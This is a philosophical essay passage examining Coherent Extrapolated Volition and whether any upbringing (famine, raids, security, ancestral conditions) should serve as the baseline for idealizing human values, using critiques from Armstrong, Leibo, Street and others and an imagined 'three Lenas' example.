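The programmers could still switch the AI off and try a different starting point. Yudkowsky's suggestions included an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, and an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. He would allow about three attempts, because searching through many more for a congenial answer would be gerrymandering. Even so, letting the programmers reject a set of baseline conditions because they dislike the result is a significant concession.

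### Safeguards

Yudkowsky included several protections against mistakes:

- The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. As spread, muddle or distance increases, it becomes less willing to act, but it still listens for objections.
- If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI does not guess. It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".
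- A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- The extrapolated people can replace the whole procedure with something they prefer.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the first of these before he finished the essay. He decided that rules requiring broad agreement might suit a later society but could make a bad starting procedure too hard to change.

The safeguards detect uncertainty better than they detect the effects of upbringing. If everyone alive had grown up with raids, their extrapolated selves might all firmly distrust strangers. Spread would be low and agreement high, so the AI would have no reason to stop unless it also simulated people with other childhoods. The Last Judge would also be influenced by upbringing and might veto a real improvement. Yudkowsky noted that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial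 marriages of 2000.

Letting the extrapolated people rewrite the procedure is more promising, because they could decide to include other childhoods. But they would make that decision with characters formed by their own childhoods.

### The Arbital version

Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It leaves out growing up together, although LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, still includes the phrase. Without it, nobody has to choose a social history to simulate. But living with others may change people in ways that considering arguments wouldn't, and the shorter list does not clearly cover those changes.

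The Arbital page also explains why the input should be existing humans. Living people can object if the programmers leave them out, and "everyone alive" is an obvious group for rivals to settle on. If animals or the dead deserve a say, the extrapolated volition of living people can give them one. A commenter replied that others could just as well propose everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or votes weighted by present influence. So the case for this baseline rests mostly on fairness and avoiding conflict, not on people alive today having especially reliable values.

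Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who would have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. CEV is supposed to give even them a way to correct their values. If it led the Greeks and modern people to the same conclusions, the baseline would matter little. Learning facts and hearing arguments might bring the two groups to agree, but nobody has shown that this would happen.

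Yudkowsky added a signed note in 2023, after Thomas Cederborg criticized one way of combining people's wishes. In that method, people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to put everyone else in Hell, which is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Without an agreement, the others can expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

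This is worse than nothing, so the spiteful 1% can demand the entire future in return for harming nobody. If they were only 0.5% of the population, the others could expect 0.495 and hold out for about half. The outcome depends heavily on how common extreme spite is. The Namibian herding study found that ordinary spite varies with conditions, although destroying a stranger's few dollars is far less extreme than wanting Hell. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this method. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

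### Does extrapolation drive people apart?

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that the more we extrapolate people's preferences, the harder it is for them to agree. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but they would vote differently, and if they could redesign the universe, each might create what the other would consider hell. Armstrong concluded that growing up together only "obscures the difficulty", and suggested finding what people agree on first and extrapolating afterwards.

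Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied under the post that CEV would mostly avoid abstract ideals. The AI would model what a Christian fundamentalist would choose if they expected the same concrete consequences as the AI did, rather than tell them that God doesn't exist and record the angry response. This answers Armstrong well where people support an ideology without picturing life under it. It helps less with Tomas and Clara, who disagree about a concrete choice and already know its consequences.

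Armstrong may also have overestimated how alike people are in everyday matters. Students in Boston and Muscat behaved similarly until they could punish each other, and then they differed greatly in whom they punished. Agreeing first would not remove the effects of upbringing either, because people would be agreeing as they are now.

Another defence is that CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple when there are two apples. Arbital similarly says that the AI should protect people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. This works when people can have different things, but not for a shared grain store or for wishes about how other people should live.

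### Values that could have developed differently

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that human values change over time, rather than being fixed from the start and gradually revealed. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Both positions are reasonable developments of the same feeling, and experience helps determine which one the child adopts. People also meet situations they have never imagined, and Ammann thinks they can't already have had a hidden opinion about all of them.

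Fundamental values can change as well as superficial ones, although Ammann accepts that they are less likely to. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it contains no chocolates still likes chocolate, but this doesn't show that their liking for chocolate is fixed.

If she is right, the child may have no single extrapolated view of violence. CEV can allow for this. Yudkowsky did not assume that people's future values already exist, and the AI is supposed to leave the choice open where those values could develop in several ways. Ammann's next premise, that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, raises a harder problem. A simulation of fifty years will include many changes, and CEV relies on people's own standards to separate growth from manipulation, but those standards can change too.

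*The Specification Trap* (2025) presents a general version of this difficulty. People with different values will also have different preferences about how to resolve the conflict, so appealing to those preferences either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. Yudkowsky's rounds do end if the answers stop changing. Starting with present people is also not entirely arbitrary, since they will live with the result. That gives them a reason to accept the starting point, but it doesn't show that their upbringing was a good one.

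### Living with disagreement

Joel Leibo and his colleagues reject the search for a common volition. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that too much discussion of AI ignores deep, lasting disagreements about values. In their view, societies work because courts, legislatures and customs keep conflicts under control, not because everyone agrees or would agree if they knew better.

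Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, call the opposing assumption, that rational people would come to agree, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace without contradiction. They propose that different communities shape the AI systems those communities use, with many overlapping authorities. They also say disagreements often survive more education, information and time to think. Such persistent disagreement is good evidence against easy convergence, but nobody has observed people under conditions as extreme as those in CEV.

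Yudkowsky's proposal is also more modest than this criticism suggests. He doubted that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover, and he allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of CEV use uncertainty to make the AI cautious, but they object that CEV still gives imagined, improved people authority over real ones.

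The best reply is that CEV could choose a world of diverse communities. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a separate extrapolation for each community, and was told that this might turn out to be a terrible idea that nobody could undo. Leibo and colleagues can respond that their institutions would keep adapting. But communities also pass on rules that developed in bad conditions, and someone like Rina, who eats one cup of rice while her sons eat three each, might need protection from her community's customs.

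### Ideals without a single endpoint

Three papers from 2026 keep the idea that people's immediate preferences shouldn't be final, but don't require everyone to reach one answer. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They expect there to be several good ways of living and want users and communities to decide which goals an AI should support. Tomas and Clara could each get help becoming the person they hope to be, but they would still have to decide together what to do with the grain. A defender of CEV could say that such joint decisions are the reason to look for a common answer.

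*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person it produces endorses it. If τ is the course of events and θ_T is the person's final set of preferences, the test is:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

The left side measures how dissatisfied the later person is with what happened, and the right side is the most dissatisfaction the test allows. The test rejects paths that people come to regret. But if a sheltered upbringing and a harsh one each produced an adult who was glad to have had it, both would pass, so the test alone isn't enough to choose between them.

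Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share CEV's aim of following people's aspirations over their current preferences, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because, however much it improves people, its standard of correctness is still what they would want. They would therefore train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and would not let any group's values override these requirements. Within those limits, cultural differences could still affect its advice.

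These requirements depend less on anyone's childhood, since a false statement about the harvest is false for everyone. Yudkowsky would probably reply that programmers who write permanent rules will make mistakes. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. This objection applies less to Kazeev and Phan's list because it is shorter and easier to check against outside evidence. The list also settles fewer disagreements, since Tomas and Clara disagree about the grain even though neither has a fact wrong.

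## Which conditions should be assumed? The candidate baselines compared

A theorist could ignore upbringing if famine and plenty changed only what people like Tomas and Clara were able to do. The table shows, for each of the six areas of research, how strong the evidence is that surroundings cause a difference and what kind of difference it seems to be.

| Condition | Disposition | Evidence that the condition is the cause | Most likely kind of effect |
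|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Spite towards rivals, sharing with people in need | Moderate for brief shortages, weak for growing up with scarcity | Mostly behavioural response |
| Market exchange | Fair treatment of strangers | Weak to moderate: a repeated association, but nobody assigned people to markets | Inherited norm |
| Unreliable courts | Punishing people who cooperate | Weak: 16 cities, some of which don't fit | Unclear, perhaps inherited norm |
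| War | Hostility to the enemy, generosity to one's own side | Strong for hostility, mixed for generosity | Developmental calibration in children, a similar lasting change in adults |
| Low mobility | Loyalty, punishment, favouring one's own group | Weak: mostly simulations and short experiments | Mostly behavioural response |
| Way of making a living | Loyalty to friends, revenge, trust in strangers | Moderate for rice farming, weak for the rest | Inherited norm |

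The theorist can therefore set aside much of the research on scarcity and mobility, where the effects seem to be mostly behavioural responses. The other effects change the values that an idealization procedure starts from. The evidence is best for war, because a lottery decided which Turkish conscripts went to the conflict zone. The best evidence about childhood comes from the mentoring trial in Cologne and Bonn, which shows that upbringing can change how people treat others. The trial did not test any of these six conditions, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a famine or a raid would change them.

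### One person, three childhoods

Suppose Lena could have grown up in a famine, in a village that raiders often attacked, or in a secure town. Call the three versions of her Famine Lena, Raid Lena and Town Lena. Each has 10 coins and can give some to a stranger. Under the idealization procedure, all three know everything relevant, including how poor the stranger is and what the other two went through. Famine Lena would still give 2 coins, Raid Lena 3 and Town Lena 5.

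These numbers are imaginary, and full information might bring real people closer together. But if differences like these remained, the theorist would have to choose one version of Lena or combine the versions. The reason for the choice could come from outside Lena, from her actual attitudes, or from the attitudes she would have after idealization.

Full information is the best example of a requirement that doesn't depend on Lena's attitudes. Someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn before she decides, whether or not she wanted to know it. But all three Lenas already have full information. The theorist could also require them to be calm or to have more empathy, but would then have to explain why a calm decision is better than an angry one. If there are no independent facts about value for calm people to notice, the theorist has to appeal to somebody's values.

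The theorist could appeal to the real Lena's values. If she thinks people judge best when they have had safe lives, Town Lena should decide. But if she also suspects that such people are naive, her values don't give a clear answer. This approach also gives her opinions about procedures more authority than everything else she cares about. Suppose she endorses a procedure and then learns that it would make her stop loving her brother. She might sensibly conclude that the procedure is faulty, but a theory that treats her endorsement as final can't allow for this.

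If Lena can be wrong about procedures, the theorist can't settle which one to use by asking which she would endorse after idealization, because the theorist would first have to choose a procedure for idealizing her. Requiring only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the person it produces endorses it, sets a test that is much too easy to pass. For example, a sect that teaches children to value obedience will produce adults who are glad that it taught them to obey.

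### People as they are now

The procedure could start with people as they are now, who will have to live with the result and can object to it. This also keeps much of the appeal of idealized preferences, because the advice comes from someone Lena can recognize as herself. If she actually grew up in the raided village, the answer under this baseline is 3 coins.

However, the answer then depends on events that seem irrelevant to it. Suppose 60% of a country's people are like Town Lena, 30% like Raid Lena and 10% like Famine Lena. Their average gift after idealization is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.1 coins. If decades of crop failure left only 10% like Town Lena and 60% like Famine Lena, the average would fall to 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.6 coins, even though nobody had discovered anything new about what we owe to strangers.

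This baseline also gives people a reason to interfere. If a future council will do whatever citizens would want on reflection, whoever runs the schools beforehand can influence the council by influencing the children. Rigidification could prevent this by fixing the definition to people alive on a certain date. But a date before the crop failures would give 4.1 coins and a date after them would give 2.6, so someone would have to defend the choice of date.

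### The conditions of our ancestors

A theorist who wanted to remove the effects of history could assume the conditions in which human dispositions evolved. A reasonable biological argument for this is that a response that evolved in one environment can misfire in another, as when a herder who lives near a police station still avoids every stranger. We might therefore look at a disposition in its original setting to see how it works when it isn't misfiring.

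But in this sense a disposition works well if it helped our ancestors leave descendants, which is a poor test of value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Men would often feel that they had to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we gave authority to ancestral conditions, we would have to count this urge as working well.

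Evolution probably doesn't favour any one of the three Lenas either. Buchanan argues that ancestral environments varied. Many of our ancestors must have known hunger, danger and good years within a single lifetime. Street thinks natural selection probably made people very flexible in adjusting their evaluative judgements to the conditions around them. If what evolved was the reaction norm itself, all three Lenas could be examples of it working as it should.

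### Safety and plenty

Most parents would want their children to grow up like Town Lena, which makes security easier to defend as a baseline than a forager's life. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, she also had fewer of the experiences that make people exclude outsiders. On the security baseline, Lena should give 5 coins.

The theorist can't choose Town Lena for her generosity without assuming the answer, so the argument has to be that she judges better. All three Lenas already have the same facts, but someone might argue that habits of thought that work well for facts should also work well for values. This is hard to check because, although we can test who is best at guessing how many strangers will repay a loan, we have no similar way to find out who was right about the gift.

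"Safety and plenty" is also too vague to give the answer 5. Suppose Town Lena's town lives by trade. If she had grown up in an equally safe and rich valley where people rarely met strangers, she might give 3 coins. The research on markets makes such a difference plausible, although it doesn't prove that trade would cause it. The theorist therefore has to specify how people in the secure place make a living, whom they meet and what their parents teach them. Each detail needs its own defence, because most parents' wish for their children to be safe doesn't justify any of them.

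### The conditions people would choose for themselves

The theorist could ask the three Lenas whose upbringing should count, and so avoid judging anyone's childhood. This is more respectful than telling Famine Lena that hunger has damaged her values. The table shows two ways they might answer.

| | Each trusts her own upbringing | All defer to Town Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Famine Lena chooses | Famine (2 coins) | Secure town (5 coins) |
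| Raid Lena chooses | Raided village (3 coins) | Secure town (5 coins) |
| Town Lena chooses | Secure town (5 coins) | Secure town (5 coins) |

If each Lena trusts her own upbringing, all three upbringings are self-ratifying, and the answer depends on which Lena we ask. Famine Lena might say that only someone who has gone hungry knows what a coin is worth, while Town Lena might think hunger has made Famine Lena anxious. Each upbringing is then a stable endpoint, like the separate attractors Yudkowsky thought different definitions of volition might lead to.

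A similar standoff can happen within one life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses him. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version of the case in which his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. He will approve of the operation if we ask him on Monday but object to it if we ask him on Tuesday.

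If all three Lenas defer to Town Lena, the answer is 5 coins whichever Lena we ask. Only the secure upbringing is then self-ratifying, because the other two Lenas reject their own. This is the best possible result for a supporter of secure conditions, and it doesn't require the theorist to assume that generosity is good.

However, it matters why the other two defer. Famine Lena may wish she had never gone hungry and still not think that well-fed people should decide what she owes to strangers. A man who lost a leg to a landmine would rather have kept it, but he may not want people with two legs to decide how much to spend on clearing mines. Famine Lena's choice supports the answer of 5 coins only if she thinks Town Lena is a better judge, not just that Town Lena had a better childhood.

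The Lenas might also defer in a circle. Famine Lena might defer to Raid Lena, who knew danger but had enough to eat. Raid Lena might defer to Town Lena, who was never afraid. Town Lena thinks hardship teaches people what matters, so she might defer to Famine Lena. If we follow their choices, we go from 2 coins to 3, then to 5, and back to 2.

We don't know which pattern is most common among real people. The studies of scarcity, war and markets measured what people gave, whom they punished and whom they trusted, but not whose upbringing they would defer to. Psychologists could ask refugees, veterans and people who have lived in safety whose judgement they would trust about helping strangers, and why. The respondents would not be fully informed, so their answers would only be a rough guide.

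### Many conditions at once

The theorist could use all three Lenas instead of choosing between them. Averaging their gifts gives (2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 coins. Alternatively, the theorist could keep only what all three agree on, which is giving at least 2 coins. The theory would then recommend giving at least 2 and leave open whether to give more.

The case for agreement is that nobody could dismiss those 2 coins as only a result of how Lena grew up. An average doesn't have this advantage, because none of the Lenas favours giving 3.3 coins and the figure depends on how many Lenas of each kind we include. If we add a Lena from another secure town who also gives 5, the average rises to 3.75, while the agreed minimum stays at 2.

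But adding more childhoods can only lower the agreed minimum or leave it unchanged. Suppose a fourth Lena was a child soldier and would give nothing. Adding her to the original three lowers the average to 2.5 coins and the agreed minimum to 0. The theorist could exclude her childhood as too damaging, but would need a standard for what counts as damage, and that standard might exclude Famine Lena's childhood too.

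Hume offers one way to deal with extreme cases. Julia Driver explains in a chapter of *Reading Parfit*, edited by Kirchin (2017), that Hume thought people could hardly discuss each other's characters if everyone judged only from their own position. So they correct for their own peculiarities by taking a more general point of view. In Hume's example, we can admire the strength of an enemy city's walls even though we would like to see them destroyed.

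Driver uses this idea to argue that the Roman emperor Caligula had no reason to harm people, even if he wanted to and harming them fitted everything else he valued, because people disapprove of killing for fun when they take the general point of view. This seems a good way to deal with one person's cruelty, but it is less helpful with the three Lenas, because caution about strangers is not peculiar to one person where everyone has grown up with raids.

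People from different backgrounds might also agree because of their shared biology. Street lists judgements that people make across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. People who thought this way would have tended to leave more descendants, which helps explain why these judgements are so common. If the theorist keeps only what every upbringing produces, much of what is left may be there because it helped our ancestors reproduce. This baseline would then share a weakness with the ancestral one.

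Agreement is therefore more useful for ruling out answers than for finding the best one. The original three Lenas disagree about how much to give, but they all reject both giving nothing and giving everything. A theorist who mainly wanted to avoid terrible mistakes might accept this, as long as the childhoods considered were not so varied that the resulting Lenas agreed on nothing.

### Conditions that track moral truth

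If some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, the theorist can choose more directly, and should assume the upbringing that makes Lena best at recognizing what we owe to strangers. The organizers of a bird survey choose observers with good eyesight for the same reason. Driver reports that Parfit believed in such truths. He thought, for example, that pain would be bad in any possible world, so its badness could not depend on how anyone grew up.

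This would justify choosing a baseline, but it gives up the original theory. Lena's idealized preferences would only be evidence of what is valuable, like the watch in Enoch's objection. It would also be hard to tell which Lena was the best observer. Town Lena is the best if the right gift is 5 coins, and Famine Lena is if it is 2, but we were hoping to find the right gift by choosing a Lena.

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin gave a reason to doubt that all beings with a conscience would discover the same truths. If people were "reared" under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought such creatures would still have a conscience, because they would feel that they ought to follow some impulses over others. But his example also gives people different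 instincts, so it changes *g* in the reaction norm as well as *e*.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would want a milder way to control the population. In effect, he predicted that bees who reflected enough would come closer to human morality. Darwin answered that many human societies had killed infant girls. This doesn't refute Sidgwick, whose claim was about what a better bee would aspire to, not what most bees would do. But Sidgwick gives no evidence for his prediction in the remark Darwin quotes.

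Street developed a similar doubt into a dilemma for realists, who think that some things are valuable independently of all our attitudes. Natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. If realists say this influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, then our values could match that truth only by luck, just as a boat drifting with the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck.

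Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived because they recognized truths about value. Street points out that this is a scientific claim and that a competing explanation is better. Parents who felt they should protect their children had more surviving children, and we can explain this without asking whether the feeling was correct.

Realists might hope that reflection can correct for natural selection's influence on our values. Street answers that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, which natural selection has influenced too. Likewise, when Famine Lena reflects on whether she is too cautious, she has to rely on other values that she also acquired during or after the famine.

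Street says that other causes could raise the same dilemma if they influence our values enough to put those values in general doubt, and if the best explanation of that influence does not involve moral truth. Upbringing seems to meet the second condition, since theories about war and markets explain people's values by danger, trade and imitation, not by whether those values are correct.

Upbringing meets the first condition less clearly, because many of the measured effects are small. A realist could accept that famine has distorted Famine Lena's view of strangers but still trust most of her other values, which she might use to correct the distortion. But comparisons within one country miss the effects of a shared history, so the total influence could be larger.

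Several philosophers have defended realism against Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, and that neither gives them anything new to worry about. But even if people can recognize moral truths, the theorist still needs to know which childhood makes them best at recognizing them.

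Another realist reply concerns the meaning of moral words. Street imagines two communities that use "good" for different things, and says that no standard independent of both their attitudes shows whose use is better. Suppose people in Famine Lena's village say you "ought" to give whatever you can spare after preparing for a bad year, while people in Town Lena's town say you "ought" to give whatever makes you and the stranger equally well off. The philosopher Timothy Williamson replies that both communities may be stating facts that don't depend on anyone's mind, because they are talking about different things. He adds that one community's distinction might be more natural than the other's, just as some ways of classifying animals are more natural than others.

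Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts much of this reply but thinks it leaves the practical question open. Lena could know what she ought to give in both the village's and the town's sense of "ought", and still have to decide how many coins to hand over. Learning that one sense was more natural wouldn't help her. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's favourite foods might all contain a particular chemical element, but this wouldn't show that its members had better taste.

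Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, however we came to have them. On this view, no upbringing has special authority, but people can still be mistaken by the standard of their own values. Raid Lena would be wrong to think outsiders deserve worse treatment if she would give up that judgement after comparing it carefully with her other values.

Driver adds that a reason can depend on what someone happens to be like without being arbitrary. A woman who chooses vanilla ice cream because she likes it has a good reason, even though she might have liked chocolate. Driver wants moral reasons to depend on something more widely shared than taste, such as our nature as social beings who have to judge and talk to one another. But all three Lenas share that nature and still disagree about how many coins to give.
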